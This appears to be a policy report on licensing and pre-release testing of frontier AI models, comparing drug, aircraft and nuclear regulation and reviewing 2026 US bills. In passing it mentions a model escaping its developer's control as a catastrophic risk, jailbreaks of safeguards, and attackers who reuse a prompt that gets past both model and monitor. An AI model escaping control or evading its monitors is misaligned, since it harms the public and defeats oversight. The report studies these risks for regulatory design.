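A US company that wants to try a new drug on people first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object. In Phase 1 trials, researchers usually give the drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers to find a safe dose. In Phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients and look for signs that it works. Phase 3 trials, which often involve thousands of patients, compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. A single phase can last from a few months to four years.

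The company then submits all its results, and FDA reviewers take 6 to 10 months to decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular group of patients. A drug that makes people's hair fall out may be acceptable for leukemia but not for headaches. The approval covers only the stated use, though doctors can legally prescribe the drug for other uses.

Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of this system comes from the trials, not from the agency's decision. They also write that a drug company earns most from its newest products, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. A frontier developer that releases several models a year would have the same reason.

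The FDA gained its power to block new drugs in stages. Under a 1906 law, the government could only inspect medicines already on the market and remove bad ones. The 1938 law that followed the poisoned medicine gave the FDA 60 days to block a new drug. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required proof that a drug works.

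### Aircraft and reactors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design, then its production. For the design, the agency and the manufacturer agree on a "certification basis," the list of requirements the aircraft must meet. Much of it comes from standing regulations and is very specific. Emergency lights, for example, must stay bright enough for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. New features get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft, had 32. The manufacturer tests prototypes on the ground and in the air. FAA pilots repeat some of the flights, but the agency delegates many other checks to the manufacturer's staff.

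A production certificate then allows the company to build copies of the approved design. This second step matters because a good design can be badly built. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 MAX in flight, and investigators found that bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft until airlines had inspected them. Every copy of an AI model is identical, so the closest equivalent would be a check on the servers, filters and test environments around the model. The open internet connection in Anthropic's hacking exercises was a fault in this surrounding setup.

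Some early support for aircraft certification came from the industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recounts that aviation leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. Such standards could reassure people who were too nervous to fly. AI developers have less to gain from this kind of reassurance, since hundreds of millions of people already use their products.

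Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the accident-prevention features required in nuclear reactors as a model for AI. Nuclear licensing also shows the risk of leaving the main decision until last. Plants traditionally need one license for construction and another for operation. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was complete by 1984 and had cost billions of dollars, but it never sold power commercially because state and local officials refused to help plan an evacuation. Since 1989, US companies have been able to apply for a combined license before construction and then show that the finished plant meets tests agreed in advance. AI developers also spend heavily before they have anything to sell, so they would benefit from knowing the tests in advance.

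### How conditional approval works, and how it fails

Conditional approval is meant to get a product to people sooner while still requiring better evidence later. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created a version called accelerated approval for serious diseases. A company can win approval based on a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. A cancer drug might qualify because it shrinks tumors, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must run a follow-up trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails or the company neglects it.

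Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how slow a withdrawal can be. The FDA approved it in February 2011 after a trial of 463 women who had previously given birth early. Of those given the drug, 37% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those given a placebo. But the trial did not establish that the babies were healthier, so the FDA required a larger trial.

The second trial ran until 2018, partly because American women could now get the drug from their doctors and had little reason to risk a placebo. Most of the roughly 1,700 participants came from Russia and Ukraine. The drug neither reduced premature births nor improved the babies' health. FDA advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal in October 2019, and the agency's staff proposed it a year later. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, arguing that the drug might still help American women at higher risk. The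 hearing did not take place until October 2022, when the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The FDA withdrew Makena in April 2023, about four years after the results became known.

The manufacturer did eventually run the trial it owed, so this is far from the worst case. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. Once a product is on sale, its maker has little to gain from a trial that might end the sales, and a regulator that withdraws it faces lawyers and worried patients. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a follow-up trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and sped up the withdrawal procedure.

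In the European Union, conditional approvals for medicines expire after one year, and the company has to apply for renewal. The regulator can therefore end an approval without starting a case against the company, but this can still take a long time. In September 2023, the European Medicines Agency's experts recommended against renewing Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease in children. Re-examinations and a European Commission request for another review kept it on the market until March 2025.

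### A conditional approval for an AI model

A license for a frontier model could combine these features. The table gives an invented example for a model that is unusually good at hacking.

| Condition | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Customers may look for flaws only in systems they own or have permission to test | The developer has to verify ownership |
| User limits | 200 vetted organizations for the first two months | Defenders outside the group have to wait |
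| Monitoring | The developer blocks attacks on outside systems and reviews a sample of sessions every week | Customers lose some privacy |
| Reporting duties | The developer reports a serious jailbreak or break-in within 72 hours | A developer that does not look has nothing to report |
| Expiry date | The approval ends after six months unless the developer submits the agreed evidence | Customers may lose a tool they depend on |

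*Certified Safe* proposes something similar, called a model deployment card. The card would set out the conditions in which the company may deploy the model, and any other deployment would be illegal. It could also require outside monitoring, secure data centers and a procedure for emergency shutdown. However, *Certified Safe* argues that certificates need no regular renewal because the technology moves so fast, and relies instead on repeated tests of the deployed model.

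Makena is still a good reason to include an expiry date. Without one, the regulator has to prove that the approval should end, and the product stays on sale during the dispute. An expiry date gives the developer a reason to deliver its evidence on time. Expiry would also be less disruptive for AI than for a drug, because many customers will have moved to a newer model by the time the approval ends. The law should extend the approval automatically if the regulator is late. It should also require the regulator and the developer to agree at the start which results would end the approval, since the FDA's advisers split 9 to 7 over Makena's failed trial.

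For an open-weight model, which nobody can recall, a conditional approval would in practice be permanent.

### What does strictness cost?

The best-known attempt to measure the cost of drug approval is economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), which studied the 1962 law requiring proof of effectiveness. American companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterward. Peltzman estimated how many drugs would have appeared without the law and how much patients would have valued them. He found little sign that the law had saved people much money by keeping useless drugs off the market. He concluded that, on balance, the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases would have.

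His critics doubt that the law caused the whole decline. New drugs were becoming less frequent before it took effect, and the decline also occurred outside the United States. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the number of new drugs per research dollar in the 1960s fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, where the rules were looser. Regulation probably explains part of the difference, but companies in both countries were finding new drugs harder to discover.

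Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is weaker still. He inferred whether drugs worked from how doctors and patients bought them, but people can keep buying a useless drug for years because many illnesses get better on their own. The government later had scientists review the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 the FDA had judged about 30% of more than 3,400 products ineffective.

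*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat, 2019) examines how strict the approval test for drugs should be for each disease. A useless drug sometimes does well in a trial by luck, and regulators conventionally accept a 2.5% chance of this. A stricter limit stops more useless drugs but also rejects more good ones.

An invented example shows why the severity of the disease matters. Suppose companies submit 100 drugs, half of which work. A strict test approves 1 useless drug and rejects 10 good ones, while a lenient test approves 10 useless drugs and rejects 2 good ones. For a deadly disease with no treatment, rejecting a good drug might do 10 times as much harm as approving a useless one. The strict test then causes 101 units of harm (1 + 10 × 10) and the lenient test 30 (10 + 2 × 10). For a mild disease, approving a useless drug with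 side effects might do 10 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. The strict test then causes 20 units (1 × 10 + 10) and the lenient test 102 (10 × 10 + 2).

Using data on the burden of different diseases, Isakov and her colleagues calculated how high a chance of approving an ineffective drug regulators should accept. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best limit was about 24% to 28%, roughly ten times the conventional one. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the conventional limit is slightly too lenient.

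This reasoning suggests that a frontier model should face different standards for different capabilities. A regulator could approve ordinary writing and coding on modest evidence but demand much more for functions useful in biology or hacking, as long as safeguards can separate the two. But the argument for leniency is weaker in AI. A dying patient who takes a useless drug chose the risk and bears most of the harm, whereas a hospital that hackers attack with a new model had no say in its release.

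### Why AI is a harder product to approve

A drug regulator knows exactly what it is approving. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so the FDA can use their combined results to judge how it will affect the next patient. Carpenter and Ezell argue that an AI model has no such fixed identity, because developers and customers keep changing it after release and it is unclear which changes make it a new product. If a retrained version causes harm, the regulator also can't be sure whether the original is dangerous. An unreleased model is also riskier than an unreleased drug, which is harmless in storage, because thieves could steal the model and use it immediately.

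Harms are also easier to anticipate in medicine. Reviewers know that many drugs damage the liver, how to detect the damage and what happens to patients afterward. In AI, people can list some dangers but can't estimate their probability, and there may be others nobody has thought of. Tests tend to cover the disasters people have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Capability tests for AI have improved since Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024, and AISI's simulated network is a good example. But according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), what to measure is still more contested in AI than in medicine or aviation, and rapid progress keeps changing what any audit before release must cover.

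Regulators of AI would also have to watch many actors. The company that builds a model may not be the one that offers it to the public, and the second company often lacks the information to test it properly. Doctors, pharmacists and insurers help control how people use drugs, but AI has few equivalents. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nobody oversees AI developers on that scale. However, frontier developers are easier to find than their customers, because the computing power they need is hard to hide.

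Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the greatest obstacles to requiring approval for AI before release are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They don't regard either as permanent, since drug approval took most of a century to develop, alongside advances in statistics and pharmacology.

A regulator would also have to decide how often a model may fail. In aviation, the usual standard for a catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion flight hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for AI and calls for public deliberation to choose one.

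Proving that a model meets a strict limit would be hard. If testers make n independent attempts and see no failure, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in a million requests, they would need about 3 million attempts without a failure. A service that handles 100 million requests a day could still give such help 100 times daily.

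Aircraft engineers show that a design meets their safety standard by calculating from the failure rates of its parts, rather than by flying it for three billion hours. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. AI safeguards are less independent, because a trick that gets past the model may also get past the filter that monitors it. Attackers also search for the one request in a million that works and then send it repeatedly, so the average failure rate in a test can badly understate the danger.

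### Gates before training and before release

*Certified Safe*, by Cole Salvador, tries to address some of these difficulties by involving the regulator early. It divides a model's life into five phases: planning, preparation for training, training, proof of compliance, and use. A company must pass a "gate" to move from one phase to the next. The first gate filters out projects that will use fewer than about 10²⁶ operations.

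To get permission to train a larger model, a company submits its design, training data, timetable, and safety and security measures. It must also predict what the model will be able to do at several points during training. The company has a reason to forecast honestly, because it will have to pay for unnecessary security if it overestimates the model's abilities and may have its training paused if it underestimates them. For example, the regulator could stop the run if the model already matched the best in the world a third of the way through training.

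The company and the regulator then write the certification basis while the model is being trained, which saves time. After training, the company runs the agreed experiments, and the regulator, which has full access to the model, repeats a secret sample of them. If the model fails a requirement, the company can change it and repeat many of the tests, or ask for approval in a more limited setting.

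*Certified Safe* says each requirement should be specific and testable, and the whole list should be comprehensive. These aims conflict. A rule such as "Emergency lights must last 10 minutes" is easy to check, but no list of equally precise rules would cover everything a general-purpose model might do. The paper suggests that early requirements might have to be broader principles, which would give the regulator more discretion and companies less certainty.

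In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes reaching a similar system in smaller steps. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval. Before release, regulators could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Companies that refused to take part could lose access to the most advanced chips. This is closer to how drug regulation developed, and it gives officials time to learn which evidence is useful. Belfield acknowledges that the approach depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power.

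Requiring approval before training can address theft and internal deployment, which approval before release misses. But the regulator has the least evidence at that stage, because the model does not exist yet. It would make sense to base early approval mainly on what an inspector can already check, such as the security of the data center and the isolation of the test environment. A refusal based on what the model can do would usually be better justified after someone has tested it.

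### Would the US Constitution allow a license?

American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block speech in advance. Requiring a license to release a model could be a prior restraint if the release counts as speech. The leading dispute, like the Fable 5 order, arose from export controls. In the 1990s, the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled that his source code was protected speech because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion and the government settled, so the ruling is not binding, but other courts have followed its reasoning.

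Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that First Amendment protection does not normally extend to a model's weights, the billions of trained numbers that make it work. He reasons that even an expert can't read them as an explanation of anything, and that their main function is to instruct a machine. He cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's observation that the best way to explain how a padlock works is with the padlock itself, yet handing one over is not speech. Rozenshtein allows exceptions, for instance if someone releases weights to protest regulation, or if a ban would prevent people from using AI models at all.

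Mark and Scher agree that weights are probably unprotected, but they think training algorithms probably are protected because engineers read and discuss them. The strongest opposition concerns what models produce. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that this output is protected because people have a right to receive information and developers have a right to editorial control, which they exercise by choosing training data and safeguards. On this view, requiring a model to refuse certain questions would regulate its developer's expression. The Supreme Court has not decided the issue.

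The uncertainty over whether model weights are speech matters less if Congress writes the law carefully. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. According to Mark and Scher, courts have required licensing systems that affect speech to provide clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and have required the government to justify any refusal. The last requirement conflicts with ordinary approval regulation, which makes the company prove that its product is safe. A law could require developers to supply the tests and still make the government defend any refusal in court.

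The current federal review's standards would be too unclear if it became compulsory. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...* that it is unclear even which models the unpublished framework covers.

If a court decided that a license restricted speech because of its content, the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think protection against biological weapons could meet this test. They point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government ban peaceful training for designated terrorist groups without proof of an imminent attack. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979, a judge did stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb,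 but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

A weaker law might not avoid these disputes either. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that a duty to disclose information may also violate the First Amendment, and describe California as an early test case.

An agency would also need clear authority from Congress. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has required explicit authorization for rules of major economic or political significance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents a paper by Kevin Frazier on whether the Constitution would allow a private body to make the decision instead. FINRA is the private organization that polices American stockbrokers under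 government supervision. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the government had reviewed the decision. A private AI licensing body might likewise need a public agency to review its refusals.

Even with clear authority, an agency could take a long time to write its standards. White House review of a draft rule can last 90 days, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule can add 90 more. That adds up to as much as eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer comments. Congress can exempt an agency from some of these steps, and Mark and Scher argue that it should do so for AI.

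## Who should decide on a release, and could they keep pace?

Congress has not given any agency clear authority to license frontier models, but in 2026 members of both parties and two leading developers proposed ways to oversee releases. Nearly all the plans call for outside testing. They differ on whether a testing agency, a cabinet secretary or a judge could stop a launch, and most depend on more testing capacity than now exists.

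### The proposals and where they stand

None of the proposals had become law by early December. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its lead Democrat, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, proposed revisions in November. The terms described here are from the July text.

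Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) were still negotiating a bill in October. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July that would require government testing of the most advanced models. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. Those that didn't would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A later Warner bill would require access 45 days before release, but a Republican objection blocked it.

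Two other House plans would create emergency powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to act against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on November 19 while seeking advice on the text.

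Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go furthest, proposing both a permit system and a ban. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

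Democrats will control the Congress that starts in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats could choose which bills get a vote, but a new law will still need Republican support, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and President Trump can veto what reaches him.

The table leaves out the Sanders and Casar bill, because no official could approve the release of a model that it bans.

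| Proposal | Covers | Who tests | Time limit and what follows | Can anyone block a release? | Who hears an appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | The most capable models | CAISI | A deadline set by law; if CAISI misses it, the developer may release | No | There is no block to appeal |
| Anthropic's June framework | Models above 10²⁵ operations from developers with high AI revenue or spending | The developer and an independent evaluator | No fixed period, but giving the evaluator too little time is a violation | Yes, for listed failings | A court, on a fast track |
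| Anthropic's October draft | Frontier models | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Evaluators report an imminent danger within 72 hours | Yes, but only a judge | Federal courts |
| Warner's bills | Frontier models | The government | Access 21 days before release (July bill) or 45 days (later bill) | Fines for withholding access (July bill) | Ordinary courts |
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger developers | The developer and, for the largest, a licensed auditor | No wait before release; emergency orders expire after 45 or 90 days | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | A Commerce Department hearing, then federal courts |
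| SAFE AI Act outline | Frontier models | The developer, with an outside check | Bill text to come | Yes, in an emergency | Bill text to come |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | In dispute | Under negotiation | Yes | A federal court |

Coverage rules can leave gaps. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), only a "very large" developer has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the government to check its safety claims and procedures. To count as very large, a company must have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A start-up that had spent $12 billion but earned only $1 billion would not need an IVO, even if it had the most capable model in the world. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. If more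 efficient training made a dangerous model possible with 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

### A test with a veto and a test without one

OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI test the most capable models and recommend fixes, but let the developer decide whether to launch. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. A testing agency without a veto gives politicians less power to misuse. It also keeps responsibility with the company, which could not tell a court after an accident that the government had approved the product.

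The weakness is that somebody else has to act on CAISI's findings. Customers might avoid a model that CAISI had criticized, and a court might treat a launch against its advice as evidence of carelessness. The blueprint would also stop federal agencies from using untested models on government systems. But it covers liability for severe harm with a single principle, and the Institute for Security and Technology points out that lawmakers would still have to turn that principle into a workable standard. Publicity also works badly for the most dangerous findings, because CAISI could not publish details that would help someone make a biological weapon.

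A veto makes the test matter even if customers and courts do nothing. It also lets officials play favorites. An administration could hold back a critic's model on thin evidence or rush to approve a supporter's. People outside the industry are concerned too. In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

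The Fable 5 order showed that the government already has something close to a veto over releases. Sexton, who favors compulsory vetting, makes this point in response to people who fear creating one. Congress could leave that power as it is or limit it.

Anthropic's June framework suggests either letting an agency act only on listed failings, or requiring it to sue the developer and let a court impose the remedy. A fixed list protects well against political misuse, but it could leave officials unable to act if CAISI found a danger that the developer's evaluator had missed.

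Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers and that Politico obtained in October. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

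Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The company had good reason to want a judge involved, because it had lost two products to an order issued after a few phone calls. But a judge needs time to hear evidence, and a stolen or openly released model can spread around the world meanwhile.

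The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary act first and defend the decision afterward. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The order states its basis and the conditions for lifting it. It expires after 45 days.
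3. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
4. The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington and to the appeals court above it.

These plans would have produced different results for Fable 5 in June. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could have published a warning about the bypass Amazon had found, and the model would have stayed on sale. Under Anthropic's October draft, the government would probably have lost in court, because much weaker models could produce the same demonstration. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could still have shut the model down that evening. The Act's 45-day limit would not have shortened the actual shutdown, which lasted 19 days. But Anthropic would have known from the start what it had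 to fix, and the government would have had to defend its evidence at a hearing.

The FRONTIER Act's limits on federal officials are looser than they look. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of large-scale harm. A secretary could argue that such a risk is present today even if the harm may be years away. The act also allows federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders, but an administration might avoid that rule by citing other grounds, such as foreign access. Congress could fix the first problem by requiring evidence that the harm itself is near.

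Sexton, by contrast, complains that the FRONTIER Act never requires anyone to decide before a launch whether to block the model. An emergency power helps when a danger appears suddenly, but it does little about a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched despite its "Critical" rating. A decision before launch would help more with such models, provided that someone competent has tested the safeguards.

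### Who should do the testing?

Public evaluators, licensed private auditors and outside experts embedded in a company have different strengths, and the embedded experts see the most. They can read the warnings that staff send one another and watch how managers respond, which a test of the finished model would not reveal. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

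Licensed auditors would have access to a narrower range of information than CAISI, but they would have a legal right to it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could demand unredacted records and assessments at any time, while CAISI depends largely on what developers volunteer. However, CAISI can consult the intelligence agencies about real attackers. Sexton notes that private companies would find it harder to get classified information.

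Embedded evaluators are less independent than bank examiners, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Anthropic and OpenAI entered their arrangements voluntarily and could decline to renew them after an embarrassing report. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Evaluators who spend years among a company's staff may also come to share its outlook.

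CAISI doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill, but it answers to the commerce secretary. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers thought well of the safeguards on Fable 5, the model the secretary had shut down. A public evaluator would be more credible if the law required it to publish its conclusions without political approval.

The main worry about private auditors is that developers would pay the IVOs that judge them. Sexton warns that poorly designed IVOs could become rubber stamps. Anthropic's October draft would allow developers to pay IVOs if the payments did not depend on the results. That rule would stop a developer from withholding a fee after a harsh report, but not from hiring a more lenient evaluator the following year.

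An experiment in India suggests a better arrangement. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

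Rechecking would be harder for AI models than for smoke, because their risk is harder to measure, but the payment method would transfer easily. Anthropic's June framework already suggests pooled funding, public ratings of evaluators and random assignment in high-stakes cases. It is stronger on this point than the draft the company showed lawmakers four months later.

The FRONTIER Act tries to keep auditors honest by setting conditions on their licenses. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It loses its license if a model it has verified turns out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This rule gives auditors a strong reason to put their doubts in writing.

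The act's definition of adequate protection is more worrying because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which amounts to writing the break-even test into law. Suppose a model would bring $24 billion in benefits but had a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. An auditor could approve it, because the expected loss is $20 billion. Many people would refuse that gamble, especially those who would share the damage but not the benefits. A limit on the chance of catastrophe, whatever the benefits, would protect them better.

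### What happened at Boeing

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how delegated checks can fail. The FAA authorizes some Boeing engineers to approve parts of a design on its behalf. For the MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without a pilot's command, using data from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about this change. The FAA group they deceived was responsible for training requirements, so manuals and training materials left MCAS out. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

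Some of Boeing's engineers had felt the conflict of interest. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites a 2016 company survey in which 39% of the responding engineers who acted for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure. The FAA had a veto throughout, but after the first crash it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, even though it had estimated that without one the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

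An AI regulator would also have to delegate, since developers know their models best and employ most of the specialists. The Boeing case suggests being careful about changes late in development, since a developer may keep training a model or alter its filters after the evaluators have begun. The law should require developers to report such changes to everyone whose decision depends on them and to let the evaluators retest the final version. Congress's 2020 aviation reform offers another safeguard by requiring the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act on its behalf and allowing penalties for managers who interfere with them.

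### Could the testers keep pace?

CAISI's budget is about $15 million a year. Sexton calls for at least $100 million, the amount also proposed by the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, and in an earlier House draft.

As an illustration, if testing were compulsory, five developers each released six models a year and each test took 45 days, testers would have 5 × 6 × 45 = 1,350 days of testing to do every year. Dividing by 365 gives 3.7, so they would need to run about four tests at all times.

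Four teams would still not be enough to prevent queues, because releases bunch together. Even if release dates were random, more than four models would need testing at once about 31% of the time, while more than seven would need it less than 4% of the time. If each team had 15 specialists who cost $300,000 a year each, four teams would cost $18 million a year, more than CAISI's whole budget, and seven would cost about $32 million. These figures leave out computers, secure buildings and research on new tests. With a budget of $100 million a year, the agency could probably afford all of this.

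Developers could pay that bill without choosing their examiners. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers, and in return the FDA has aimed to finish reviews by target dates. Spread over 30 evaluations, $100 million comes to about $3.3 million each. A developer with six releases a year would pay about $20 million, or 2% of a $1 billion research budget. The agency might come to see developers as its customers, so Congress should set the fees and keep them independent of the results.

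Money alone would not guarantee good tests. AISI's Zero Energy network took five months to build and four days to use on GPT-6.2 Astra, and AISI will need a harder test for that model's successors. A regulator that had such tests ready for every major risk might not need 45 days, but 45 days would be far too short to design them after each model arrived. Much of the money should therefore go to building tests between releases, which does not delay any product.

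Skilled staff may be harder to find than funding. OpenAI's blueprint proposes faster hiring, competitive pay and temporary government posts for industry experts. The posts would bring in current knowledge, but an evaluator who expects to return to a developer has a reason not to offend it. Requiring a waiting period before that return would reduce the conflict of interest but make recruitment harder.

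Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, recommends that the government do the testing at first and gradually hand it over to approved private companies if a healthy market develops. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no such market exists yet and that building one will take time. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that, with only about five frontier developers, a government service could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The case for private auditors would be stronger if the number of developers grew, or if an administration used CAISI for political ends.

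A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when the testers miss it. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer could then release its model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the strength of the requirement would then depend on CAISI's capacity. A Congress that disliked the tests could disable them by cutting CAISI's budget, without voting for repeal. But if missed deadlines blocked releases, the same cut would stop the release of every new frontier model. A fairer rule would allow one short extension, with access for vetted users in the meantime, and then permit release unless the agency could justify an emergency order.

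### Should federal rules replace state laws?

Federal preemption means a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argues in a draft statute for preempting state rules on how developers design, train, test and release models. He says differing state rules discourage innovation, fragment safety practices and especially hurt start-ups and open-source developers. A frontier developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so a strict rule in one large state could in effect decide what people in the other 49 can use. Complying with different states' report formats and incident definitions also costs money without making anyone safer.

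States have nevertheless done most of the lawmaking so far. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance nationally and abroad. A federal law that replaced California's with weaker duties would leave the public worse off. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the Senate for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. In its letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition warned against trading "strong state laws" for "weaker federal standards."

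The House sponsors have already narrowed their plan. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, called it the best attempt yet at a federal framework but opposed passing it unless it had narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

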